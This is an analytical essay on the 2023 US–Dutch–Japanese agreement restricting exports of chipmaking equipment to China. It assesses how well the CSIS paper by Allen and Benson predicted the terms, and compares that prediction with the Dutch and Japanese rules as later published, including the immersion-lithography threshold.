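# The CSIS analysis of the January 2023 US–Dutch–Japanese deal on chipmaking-tool exports

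## The January 2023 deal and what was public about it

In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. None of the three governments published the terms. On 1 March 2023 Gregory C. Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. They tried to work out which machines Dutch and Japanese companies would have to stop selling, and to which buyers in China. They based their answer on the market position of the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, the design of the American rules that preceded the deal, and Dutch export law, with some confirmation from unnamed people who knew the deal.

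### The machines and who makes them

A chip factory builds circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A deposition machine lays down a film of metal or insulating material. The factory coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called resist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it by shining light through a patterned transparent plate called a photomask. Another machine develops the resist, which leaves part of the film bare, and an etching machine removes the bare part. Inspection and measurement tools, known as process control, detect faults along the way. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, so a factory that lacks one kind of machine cannot make up for it with more of another.

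No country supplies all the tools needed to make chips. American firms are the only or dominant suppliers of several kinds of deposition, etching and process control equipment, and CSIS reports that nearly every Chinese chip factory depends on American machines. Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 percent of the world market in 2019 for steppers and scanners, the lithography machines that project the pattern. The Dutch company ASML leads that market, and Nikon is one of its Japanese competitors. Japan also dominates the supply of tools that process resist and electron-beam tools used to make photomasks.

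Lithography machines differ mainly in the wavelength of light they use, because shorter wavelengths can print finer detail. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and only ASML makes them. The next most advanced are the three types of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine. Argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines use 193 nm light and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets the lens focus a finer pattern. ArF dry machines use the same light without the water, and krypton fluoride (KrF) machines use 248 nm light. I-line machines, the oldest of the five types, use 365 nm light and are not DUV. I-line was already in wide use by the mid-1980s, while KrF dates from the late 1980s, ArF dry from the late 1990s and ArF immersion from the mid-2000s. Chipmakers still buy new models of all three DUV types, which cost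 less than EUV machines and are simpler to run.

### The October 7 rules on equipment

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, justified the rules by pointing to China's use of such chips in weapons design, military AI and surveillance.

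The part on equipment starts from a definition of an advanced factory. A factory in China crosses the line if it makes any of the following:

- logic chips (processors) with non-planar transistors, or at the 16/14 nm generation or below;
- DRAM, the short-term memory of a computer, at 18 nm or below;
- NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers.

The usual non-planar transistor is the FinFET, whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin. Chipmakers generally adopted it at about 16 nm, so the first threshold is commonly called "16 nm FinFET".

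Two controls then apply. One is list-based, so the item itself triggers the need for a licence, whoever the buyer in China is. The Bureau created a new entry on its control list, 3B090, covering 11 types of equipment. All 11 are deposition tools, and the descriptions are narrow. One item covers machines that electroplate cobalt. Another covers machines that can fill openings less than 40 nm wide with tungsten or cobalt, leaving no gaps, in structures more than five times as deep as they are wide. According to CSIS, these tools are used only to make chips beyond the thresholds, and no foreign company sold a substitute. The entry contains no lithography machines.

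The other control is based on end use. An exporter needs a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction, even an ordinary one, if the exporter knows that it will be used to make chips at a factory beyond the thresholds. This covers the much larger class of machines that can make both old and new chips. Allen and Benson write that such machines need no licence unless the factory is an advanced one, which slightly understates the requirement. An exporter who does not know what the factory makes also needs a licence, at least for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. Another clause covers items for building chipmaking equipment inside China.

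SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, is an example of how the two controls combine. By 2022 some of its factories were mass-producing 14 nm chips, while others made older generations such as 28 nm and 55 nm. Both controls apply to the 14 nm factories. American suppliers need a licence to sell them any machine, listed or not, and the Department of Commerce applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless there is a special reason to agree. SMIC's 28 nm factories cannot get the 11 listed tools either, but the October 7 rules deliberately let them buy the rest. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, said that month that the rules did not impede older chips, "things for washing machines and the like". He was speaking at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *A Conversation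 with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

Officials also consider who owns a factory in China. They judge the application case by case if the company that runs the factory has its headquarters in the United States or in a country on one of two American lists of trusted countries. They look at the level of technology, the customers and the company's compliance plans. Three foreign chipmakers with factories in China, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, soon obtained one-year permissions to carry on, as CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* recounts. On 23 February 2023 Estevez said that Washington would probably cap the level of technology such factories could reach.

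### Why Washington needed the two allies

The United States had issued these rules alone, and they had limited reach over foreign machines. For chips, it had used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or software. Swanson (2023) noted in the New York Times report *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* that these measures covered chips but not the machinery for making them. The October 7 rules forbade American citizens and companies to service foreign machines in advanced Chinese factories without a licence, and ASML reportedly told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rules. But the rules did not stop ASML or Tokyo Electron, a large Japanese toolmaker, from selling machines that contained no controlled American items.

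One danger was backfilling, in which foreign firms sell China the kinds of equipment that American firms no longer may. In October 2022 this was still only a prospect. Estevez told his audience at CNAS that only American companies made the "11 or so tools" on the new list, that ASML or Tokyo Electron could develop their own over time, and that he expected a deal with the allies before they did. The controls could have given foreign firms a financial reason to try. Without them, CSIS explains, a Dutch or Japanese firm would have had to spend billions of dollars on research to win a small and unprofitable share of a market that Americans dominated. With the Americans barred from China, the same firm might have had the Chinese market to itself, and could later have used its new products to compete with them elsewhere. Allen and Benson thought China would need decades to replace the missing equipment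 by itself, and perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. They show no calculation for either figure, and the second is hard to reconcile with the research spending they describe.

According to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, trade lawyer Clete Willems told a US House committee on 7 February 2023 that some Dutch and Japanese companies had at first suggested the American rules would help their business in China. Benson told Swanson that the Dutch and Japanese, too, worried that foreign competitors would take their place if they left the Chinese market. By acting first, the US government hoped to show that it would bear costs before asking others to do so.

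Washington's other reason for seeking the deal was lithography. American firms do not dominate that market, and no Chinese company made machines that came close to the Dutch and Japanese ones. Only the Dutch and Japanese governments could cut off that supply.

Countries usually coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a post-Cold War group that includes all three countries. Members agree to require export licences for everything on a common list of munitions and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They also agree to share information about their exports, but each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Any change to the list requires every member's consent. Russia is a member, and according to CSIS, it had made clear after the sanctions that followed its 2022 invasion of Ukraine that it would veto any change. A separate agreement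 among the three governments avoided the veto, but each then had to find its own legal basis for new controls.

### What came out between 27 January and 1 March

The Netherlands was already refusing licences for EUV machines bound for China, and this was well known. CSIS and the Associated Press article *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) both say the refusals began in 2019. Caixin (2023), a Chinese business news outlet, traced the policy to American pressure that began in 2018, after which Dutch officials stopped renewing ASML's export licences. ASML kept shipping older types of machine to China, and Washington now wanted to limit those shipments too.

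President Joe Biden met the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers separately in January. On Friday 27 January, Japanese and Dutch officials held talks in Washington with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) gave the first account of the result the same day. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that the two allies would extend some of the October controls to their own companies, that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China "at least some immersion lithography machines", and that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. The governments planned no announcement, and putting the measures into force could take months. Bloomberg did not specify which immersion machines the deal covered, but it had mentioned them a month before Allen and Benson concluded that the deal probably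 drew its line at immersion lithography, so their conclusion was less new than it may look.

Other outlets confirmed that a deal existed but added little about its contents. Swanson had one source for the claim that the deal included at least some limits on DUV equipment. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and some of the outlets may have spoken to the same people.

On 28 January, ASML (2023) wrote that "steps have been made towards an agreement", that the agreement would concern advanced chipmaking technology "including but not limited to advanced lithography tools", and that the measures still had to become legislation. It expected no material effect on its financial outlook for 2023, since its Chinese business was mostly in older generations of chips. The phrase "not limited to" was a useful hint that the agreement would reach beyond lithography, ASML's own business. But a day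 later ASML told Durbin and Madhani that it knew no details of the agreement, and one of Caixin's sources said that Dutch officials had not yet briefed local firms.

The governments said almost nothing publicly about the deal. Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, warned on the day of the talks that any result might not become "very visible". Asked that Friday whether a chip agreement had come up, Biden replied that they had talked about many things, "but a lot of it is private". The US came closest to official confirmation on 31 January, when Don Graves, the deputy secretary of commerce, told reporters, "We can't talk about the deal right now" (Alper and Shepardson, 2023, *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China*). He suggested that they try "our friends in Japan and the Netherlands". The same day, Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura,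 declined to give details of what he called a diplomatic matter, according to his ministry's transcript (METI, 2023, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*).

Nishimura went further two weeks later, on 14 February, when he said that Japan "has not made decisions" on any tighter controls on chipmaking equipment (METI, 2023, a second transcript under the same title). The reporter's question had mentioned that China was the largest foreign market for Japanese toolmakers, with a third of sales. Nishimura's answer is compatible with a deal in principle for which nobody had yet drafted the Japanese controls. An influential ruling-party lawmaker had said something similar on 8 February. Takenaka and Kelly (2023), in *Japan may opt for milder chip-equipment curbs on China than U.S*, reported for Reuters his view that Japan might choose milder curbs than the American ones even though it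 had agreed to restrict exports.

The usual explanation for the silence was fear of Chinese retaliation. Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), the law firm's client briefing dated 28 February, repeated this explanation from press reports. It also relayed reports that Japan planned to amend a ministerial ordinance in the spring without naming China. The firm could cite no official details from either government.

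Allen and Benson published the next day. Some officials had told them that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the parties had not settled every detail. Allen and Benson expected the full details to become public only when the Dutch and Japanese governments issued their rules, months later. They warned that the Dutch might never publish some changes, such as a move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. The first official outline came sooner, on 8 March, when the Dutch government announced controls on what ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) described as the most advanced deposition and immersion tools. Japan's plan to restrict 23 types of equipment, which the BBC's *US-China chip war* reported, followed.

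## How the CSIS paper worked out the likely terms

### What each ally could withhold

Allen and Benson inferred from the Dutch and Japanese positions in the equipment market that Washington wanted a promise that Dutch and Japanese companies would not replace US suppliers in China, and an end to those companies' sales of advanced lithography equipment there.

For lithography, the CSIS paper relied on *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covers each category of the equipment market, using 2019 sales figures. The market for EUV scanners was worth $3.1 billion, and the market for ArF immersion scanners, which ASML shared with Nikon, was worth $5.8 billion. No Chinese firm had a product in either market. Khan and colleagues called these machines "China's top chokepoint",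 meaning that advanced chipmaking needs them and only the United States and its allies produce them.

CSIS counts resist processing tools and electron-beam tools as lithography equipment, along with scanners. Electron-beam tools draw a pattern directly with a beam of electrons, which is too slow for mass-producing chips but suits making photomasks, because a factory can print many chips from a few masks. Japan was strongest in resist processing, where it was the key producer of the tools that work alongside EUV and immersion scanners. Khan and colleagues list American and German makers of electron-beam tools as well as Japanese ones, so a Japanese ban alone would not have cut China off from these tools.

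Allen and Benson could infer from a country's market position what it could usefully offer, but not whether it had offered it. People with knowledge of the deal confirmed to them that it restricted exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and included an agreement to prevent backfilling. The paper attributes nothing else about the deal's contents to unnamed sources, except that some officials preferred the word "understanding". It does not give the number or nationality of these sources. It also does not report that anyone named a particular type of DUV machine. If someone had, Allen and Benson would have had little need for the rest of their argument.

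### Where Washington would have wanted the line

The October 7 rules were the best public evidence of what American officials wanted. Allen and Benson called it "a safe assumption" that Washington had asked the allies for rules with the same goals, adapted to what each country made. That is a reasonable guess about what Washington requested, but the agreed terms could have been milder, since negotiators often settle for less than they ask for and at least one Japanese lawmaker was already predicting milder curbs.

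Allen and Benson then had to decide which lithography machines were good enough for chips beyond the October thresholds. EUV was an easy case because the Dutch were already refusing licences for it. They ruled out I-line as too old for advanced chips, which left ArF immersion, ArF dry and KrF. The choice among these is easier to follow with the CSET figures from Khan and colleagues, who put the most advanced generation each type supports at 150 nm for KrF, 65 nm for ArF dry and 7 nm for ArF immersion. The American threshold for logic chips, 16 nm, falls between the limits for ArF dry and ArF immersion.

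In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress had set up, proposed in *Technology Protection* that the three countries align their licensing of high-end equipment, "particularly EUV and ArF immersion", toward a presumption of denial. The commission's more detailed *Blueprint for Action* explained that such equipment can produce chips at 16 nm and below. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, had recommended the same controls and suggested exempting factories in China that belong to American or allied firms. The October 7 rules adopted the 16 nm threshold, the presumption of denial and softer treatment for foreign owners. Allen and Benson, who cite the commission and the first CSET report, thought the evidence "strongly suggests" a line at ArF immersion.

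The agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than it seems. Both list almost the same accessories for control (resist processing tools, light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers), so one may well have drawn on the other. Both were also advising the government, and advice from 2021 is only indirect evidence of what officials negotiated in 2023.

A harder problem is that immersion scanners are also used to make older chips. Khan writes that factories need them at 28 nm and that SMIC used them even at 40 nm. Yet the October 7 rules deliberately let Chinese 28 nm factories keep buying general-purpose equipment. By the logic of those rules, immersion scanners are general-purpose equipment and should be subject to an end-use control. A list-based ban would go much further. Khan projected the Chinese market for equipment to make chips at 28 nm and below at $7.5 billion in 2021, compared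 with $1.1 billion at 16 nm and below. Allen and Benson described a restriction on immersion machines as a way to block future progress and push China toward older chips, but did not discuss its effect on 28 nm factories. They did expect the allies to consider a factory's level of technology, which would have brought the restriction closer to an end-use control.

Allen and Benson also considered whether China could make its own machines, because an export control achieves little if the buyer can find a substitute. China's leading lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was marketing KrF and ArF dry systems. According to CSIS, its best dry machines were still prototypes, and its DUV scanners were more than fifteen years behind Dutch and Japanese ones. Khan and colleagues had reported in 2021 that Chinese factories were not using SMEE's 90 nm machine for mass production,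 and that the company planned an immersion machine by 2021 or 2022. In December 2022 the US Commerce Department put SMEE on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Allen and Benson thought the listing probably helped persuade the Dutch and Japanese, because it would hold back a future competitor.

SMEE's weakness supports the inference that the deal banned immersion machines, since China had no replacement for them. But it does little to rule out a stricter ban that also covered dry and KrF machines. If SMEE's dry and KrF machines were as poor as CSIS describes, a ban on foreign ones would also have hurt China.

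### What Dutch law allowed

Sebastiaan Bennink, a Dutch export-control lawyer, told CSIS that his government could draw on three sources of legal authority: the Wassenaar Arrangement, EU regulations and new legislation from the Dutch parliament. Allen and Benson expected the government to avoid new legislation. The governing coalition had a thin majority, and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government had indicated that it needed a new law. ASML, however, believed that parliament would have to pass one.

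The Wassenaar controls covered only ASML's most advanced scanners. They apply to scanners that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or whose smallest printable feature, calculated by a prescribed formula, is 45 nm or less. The EU list applies the same two tests, as the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) shows. ArF machines fall outside both tests because they use light of exactly 193 nm and the formula gives even immersion machines a feature size above 45 nm. The Dutch could already refuse licences for EUV scanners under these rules, and were doing so. Allen and Benson therefore concluded that the new deal must have gone "beyond Wassenaar and beyond EUV". This follows only if the deal changed something for Dutch scanners, but press reports about immersion machines made that likely.

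CSIS does not mention that the same list already covered some electron-beam tools, including mask-writing tools that meet set limits on beam size and on how accurately the beam places a pattern. A government could tighten its policy on those tools simply by refusing more licences.

CSIS was right that an EU-wide control would be difficult, but it gave the wrong reason. It said that EU export controls need the unanimous consent of the member states, and cited the 2022 measures against Russia as a rare case where they had it. That fairly describes sanctions, but the EU has a separate procedure for its list of dual-use goods. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) lets the European Commission update the list itself, in line with what members have accepted in the multilateral regimes. The Council of the EU also says that decisions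 about the list are made within those regimes. The obstacle was therefore again Wassenaar, which decides by consensus and includes Russia.

This left Article 4 of the same regulation, which allows a member state to require a licence for an unlisted item in certain cases, including when the item is or may be intended for use in connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. American officials had justified the October 7 rules partly by citing China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Allen and Benson argued that the Dutch could use the same reasoning. The cabinet could then impose a licence requirement and a presumption of denial without a vote in Brussels or in the Dutch parliament.

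The CSIS paper also suggested that Washington had stressed the weapons connection "loudly and repeatedly" in part to remind the Dutch of Article 4. It gives no evidence of that intention, and it contains a simpler explanation, that American officials had to show their rules fell within American legal authority. Article 4 is also a poor fit for the supposed deal, because it depends on the buyer's intended use and the deal would restrict machines by type, with the line at ArF immersion. The connection to weapons is indirect as well, since the scanner is used to make chips, some of which go into supercomputers, and only some of those simulate weapons.

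Allen and Benson did not mention another option in the regulation, Article 9, which the Dutch government later used. Under this article, member states keep national control lists, which other members can apply to their own exporters, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. Allen and Benson also did not examine Japanese law in any detail, so this part of their argument applies only to the Netherlands.

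CSIS thought the Dutch might still try to bring in the rest of Europe later. Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, had argued that they should and would, to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation and keep ASML's European suppliers together. CSIS found his argument persuasive and pointed to friendly remarks by Dutch and EU politicians and to Germany's recent decision to block a Chinese takeover of a chip factory. It saw the possibility of wider European controls as another reason for a line at immersion. Most Chinese factories made older chips, so other Europeans would find this line easier to accept than one at ArF dry or KrF.

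### Patel's objection

Within days of the January talks, Dylan Patel, an analyst at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in the firm's *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* that drawing the line at immersion lithography would leave China too much. Chipmakers can get finer patterns from an old machine by patterning the same layer in several steps. Patel considered a version called self-aligned quadruple patterning, in which the factory prints widely spaced lines, deposits a film along both sides of each and strips out the original, so that one line becomes two. It then repeats the process to get four.

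Patel used the standard formula for the smallest feature that a machine can print, CD = k1 × λ / NA. Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the lens collects, and k1 is a factor for the difficulty of the process, with a physical limit of 0.25. He took the smallest distance from one metal wire to the next in chips made by TSMC. For its 7 nm generation the distance is 40 nm. With quadruple patterning the machine only has to print lines 160 nm apart, which are 80 nm wide. A dry ArF machine with an aperture of 0.93 can do this at a k1 of 80 × 0.93 / 193, or 0.385. His other results were also well above the limit:

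| Chip generation | Distance between wires | Machine | k1 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 28 nm | ArF immersion, NA 1.35 | 0.391 |
| 7 nm | 40 nm | ArF dry, NA 0.93 | 0.385 |
| 16/12 nm | 64 nm | KrF, NA 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 16/12 nm | 64 nm | KrF, NA 0.8 | 0.413 |

He concluded that to stop China from making more 14 nm chips, the allies would also have to withhold dry ArF machines and some KrF machines. He admitted that the economics would be poor, but estimated that even doubling lithography costs would make a 14 nm wafer only about 19 percent more expensive.

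Allen and Benson answered that this "might be true in theory", but that in practice it would be extremely difficult to make advanced chips at competitive quantity, quality and price in a factory with only old equipment. They added that the Wassenaar formula does not account for repeated patterning. That is correct, and it determines which machines the Dutch could control under the existing list. But Patel was asking which machines a ban would have to cover to work, and he had based his calculation on the distance between wires, not on the legal measure.

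CSIS gave no cost figures to set against Patel's 19 percent. It had also observed that Chinese subsidies let companies put market share in older chips ahead of profit, which makes a competitive price a doubtful test. Its doubts about quality are more convincing, because repeated patterning needs very accurate alignment and Patel did not work out whether the older machines were accurate enough. TSMC and SMIC had already made 7 nm chips without EUV, but they used immersion scanners, and Patel had only a calculation for dry ArF and KrF machines.

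Later concern has centred on the immersion machines themselves. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, treats repeated patterning on DUV machines as China's way around the EUV ban. The institute warns that the Chinese company Huawei will be able to print huge quantities of cutting-edge chips unless the allies further restrict the purchase and upgrading of older machines.

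Patel had also reported that the agreement was still verbal and, in lithography, covered only ArF immersion. He called this "our understanding" and gave no source. Allen and Benson cite only his objection, although he had described the same limit a month before they did.

### How sure the authors were

For items other than scanners, the argument relies more on analogy. The October 7 rules restrict components and expertise as well as finished machines, so Allen and Benson supposed that the allies would do the same. Khan had looked to the United States and Germany to control the light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers that go into EUV scanners, but Germany was not a party to the deal, which limited how far it could restrict components. CSIS urged Germany to join. For consulting services, Allen and Benson had little evidence beyond the American example. Wolf argued in *Kevin Wolf Testimony*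 that allies needed substantially more legal authority to control services outside the multilateral regimes, which is a reason to doubt that the Dutch and Japanese governments could have promised much.

Restricting materials would matter more. Khan compares photoresist to printer ink, because a factory uses it up and must keep buying more. A ban would therefore weaken even factories that already had their machines, and Japanese firms dominate the supply. But Che reported in the South China Morning Post that nobody knew whether the deal covered high-end photoresist, and SemiAnalysis called the lack of any such restriction a significant hole. Midway through its paper, CSIS wrote that "at least some" of the other equipment and materials that the allies dominate were "likely" in the deal. In the conclusion it was less certain, writing that the deal "may have" covered them, and only where they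 were real chokepoints.

The paper's warning that the Dutch might never publish a change in licensing policy matters most for goods already on the control lists, such as EUV scanners and some electron-beam tools. Officials can change the licensing policy for these goods without amending any regulation, so the lack of a published change would not disprove a claim that the policy had changed. The table lists the paper's nine main claims.

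| No. | Claim | Confidence the authors gave it | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The allies will prevent backfilling | Stated as fact | Unnamed sources; market position |
| 2 | The allies will bar sales of EUV and ArF immersion scanners | Fact for advanced lithography in general; "most likely" for the line at immersion | Unnamed sources for lithography; US thresholds, the 2021 reports and Dutch law for the line |
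| 3 | The ban includes electron-beam and resist processing tools | Stated as fact; "most likely" only at advanced levels | The authors' broad definition of lithography; Japan's market position |
| 4 | The deal covers components for lithography machines | "Likely" | The October 7 rules; SMEE's need for foreign parts |
| 5 | The deal restricts consulting services | "May have", and "more speculative" | The October 7 rules |
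| 6 | The deal covers materials, chemicals and a much wider range of equipment | "May have", where these are real chokepoints | Japan's market position |
| 7 | Licensing will depend on who owns the Chinese factory and how advanced it is | "Likely" | The October 7 rules |
| 8 | The Dutch can act through Article 4 of the EU regulation | No stated probability; a legal and convenient route | Bennink's account of Dutch law; the American emphasis on weapons |
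| 9 | The EU will eventually adopt the controls | No stated probability; a possibility the authors favour | Duchâtel's argument; remarks by European politicians |

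## Which tools the Dutch and Japanese rules covered

On 8 March 2023, a week after the CSIS paper came out, the Dutch government outlined its planned controls in a letter to parliament. METI, the Japanese trade ministry, released draft rules on 31 March and took public comments until 29 April. It issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The Dutch order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, on 30 June and took effect on 1 September.

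Japan requires a licence to export the listed equipment to any country, and the Netherlands requires one for any destination outside the EU, so neither country singled out China. The lists can be used to check CSIS's claims about which machines the two governments would control, but a listing doesn't mean that China can't buy the machine, because the government may still grant a licence.

### The line at immersion scanners

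Allen and Benson had expected the line to fall at ArF immersion. Both governments drew it with the resolution test from the Wassenaar list, after changing one number. The test gives each scanner a minimum resolvable feature size (MRF), in nanometres:

MRF = wavelength × K / numerical aperture

A machine meets the test if the result is 45 nm or less. K is 0.35 in the EU's version of the Wassenaar entry, reproduced in EUR-Lex (2022), but 0.25 in both the Dutch and Japanese rules. K corresponds to k1 in Patel's formula, where 0.25 is the physical limit for a single exposure. Lowering K to 0.25 therefore removes the earlier allowance for practical difficulty and treats every machine as if it printed the finest pattern that physics permits.

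For an immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35, the old formula gives 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or 50 nm, which is outside the control. The new one gives 193 × 0.25 / 1.35, or 36 nm, which is well inside it. The older types stay outside under both values:

| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | MRF with K = 0.35 | MRF with K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArF immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
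| ArF dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| KrF | 248 nm | 0.93 | 93 nm | 67 nm |

With K at 0.25, a 193 nm machine meets the test only if its aperture is at least 193 × 0.25 / 45, or about 1.07. A lens that works in air cannot have an aperture above 1, so no dry ArF machine can meet the test. A KrF machine would need an aperture of 1.38. The new constant therefore separates immersion from dry lithography, as CSIS had predicted. Neither government extended the control to the older types, though Patel had thought this necessary.

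Japan applied only this test. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a law firm's briefing by Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023), lists the items in METI's draft. The only conditions in the scanner item are the type of machine, the wavelength and the 45 nm limit, so an old immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 needs a licence, as the newest one does.

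The Dutch added a second condition, under which a scanner needed a licence only if its dedicated chuck overlay (DCO) was also 1.50 nm or less. The chuck is the part that holds the wafer. The Dutch order defines DCO by how far a new pattern is out of line with one that the same machine printed earlier, so a smaller figure means a more accurate machine.

In its statement of 8 March, ASML had already said that the controls would not cover all immersion tools. The Dutch government had referred to the "most advanced" ones without defining them, and ASML took this to mean the NXT:2000i and later models. The 1.50 nm limit covered the same models and excluded the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which are also immersion scanners and have the same resolution.

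This exception spared China's 28 nm factories, which Allen and Benson had left out of their discussion of an immersion ban. ASML wrote that customers focused on older generations were "well served with less advanced immersion lithography tools". The Dutch order let these customers keep buying such tools without a licence.

The overlay limit is also relevant to Patel's objection. The MRF formula still did not account for repeated patterning, but the overlay limit identified the scanners whose alignment best suited that technique. CSIS had not foreseen this kind of test.

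Allen and Benson were right about the type of machine the rules covered. Japan's rule covered the whole type, but the Dutch rule covered only part of it. The Dutch exception mattered more than Japan's stricter rule because ASML leads the market. Bloomberg's report of 27 January, that the Dutch would bar "at least some" immersion machines, was closer to the Dutch rule of 2023.

The United States moved first to narrow the gap, extending its controls in October 2023 to a much larger set of chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. The additions included immersion scanners with a DCO above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, such as the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. This extension is equally consistent with a January deal that covered only the newest Dutch machines and with a broader Dutch promise that The Hague had only partly kept, so it does not settle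 what the governments agreed.

The Netherlands adopted the same range on 7 September 2024. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), trade minister Reinette Klever attributed the decision to technological advances that had increased the security risks of exporting these machines. The explanatory note to the amendment, Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), estimated that it would add nine licence applications at first and five a year after that. Officials had expected the original order to result in 24 applications at first and then 20 a year.

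From that date the Dutch rule was close to what CSIS had predicted, although immersion scanners with a DCO above 2.40 nm still needed no Dutch licence. American legislators have since proposed the MATCH Act, which would target immersion DUV systems, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

### The other equipment and the backfilling claim

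Scanners took up one of the six equipment entries in the Dutch order of 2023. The other five were:

- pellicles for EUV machines, which are thin membranes that keep dust off the photomask;
- equipment for making those pellicles;
- machines that build up films of "work-function" metal one layer of atoms at a time (this metal sets the voltage at which a transistor switches);
- machines that grow crystalline silicon or silicon-germanium on a wafer at 685 °C or less, after cleaning its surface in a separate chamber;
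- machines that fill gaps less than 25 nm wide between metal wires with an insulating material, leaving no holes.

The order also covered specially designed parts and accessories for all of this equipment, and the software and technology needed to develop, produce or use it. CSIS had thought controls on lithography components "likely", and the Dutch rules did include them. It had been less sure about controls on consulting services. Neither government listed consulting itself, but both restricted the transfer of technology for the listed machines, which would cover at least some consultants' advice.

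Japan's list was much longer. According to Nakagawa and colleagues, it raised the number of controlled categories of chipmaking equipment from 10 to 33. The International Energy Agency's summary, *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*, has a table that sorts the 23 new items by process step, alongside the American list of October 2022 and two versions of the Dutch list. The table lists crystal growth under deposition and pellicles under lithography.

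| Process step | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 | Netherlands, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Lithography | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Etching | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaning | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection and measurement | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 23 | 6 | 18 |

The counts are a rough guide, because one entry may describe a single process and another several alternatives. Japan and the United States each list eleven deposition items, but that does not mean Japan copied the American list. Japan's items include one for machines that coat EUV photomasks with reflective film and one for machines that grow crystalline silicon.

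The Dutch and Japanese lists differ in length but share much of their wording. Both include the 45 nm test with the new constant, and both cover EUV pellicles, pellicle-making equipment and crystal growth. Both also control machines that fill gaps under 25 nm with an insulator whose dielectric constant is below 3.3. (A lower dielectric constant means less electrical interference between neighbouring wires.) Officials in the two countries are unlikely to have chosen the same figures independently, so they probably worked from a common draft. Another hint is that the Dutch order's deposition entries are numbered d.12 and d.19, with none in between, as if officials had picked them from a longer list.

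Japan's list is good evidence for CSIS's claim that the allies had agreed to prevent backfilling. The American list mainly covered tools for depositing metals such as cobalt and tungsten. Japan controlled equipment for certain tungsten and ruthenium films, along with several kinds of machine that form metal layers in a vacuum. A Japanese firm would therefore often have needed a licence to replace an American supplier of such tools.

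The Dutch order of 2023 gives the claim less support. Its only entry for depositing metal covered work-function metals. It had none for electroplating cobalt or for filling narrow openings with tungsten or cobalt, two of the processes on the American list. According to the explanatory note, a very small number of Dutch companies made the listed equipment, which suggests that officials concentrated on what those companies already made. But backfilling concerns what companies might start to make. Under this order, a Dutch firm could have developed a machine for electroplating cobalt and exported it without a licence, unless some other control applied. The Dutch may still have promised to prevent this and planned to add entries if needed.

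The other half of the American rules kept even ordinary machines out of advanced Chinese factories, which no list of items could do. For example, a Japanese etching machine that fell short of the listed specifications stayed off the list even if the buyer was a factory making 14 nm chips.

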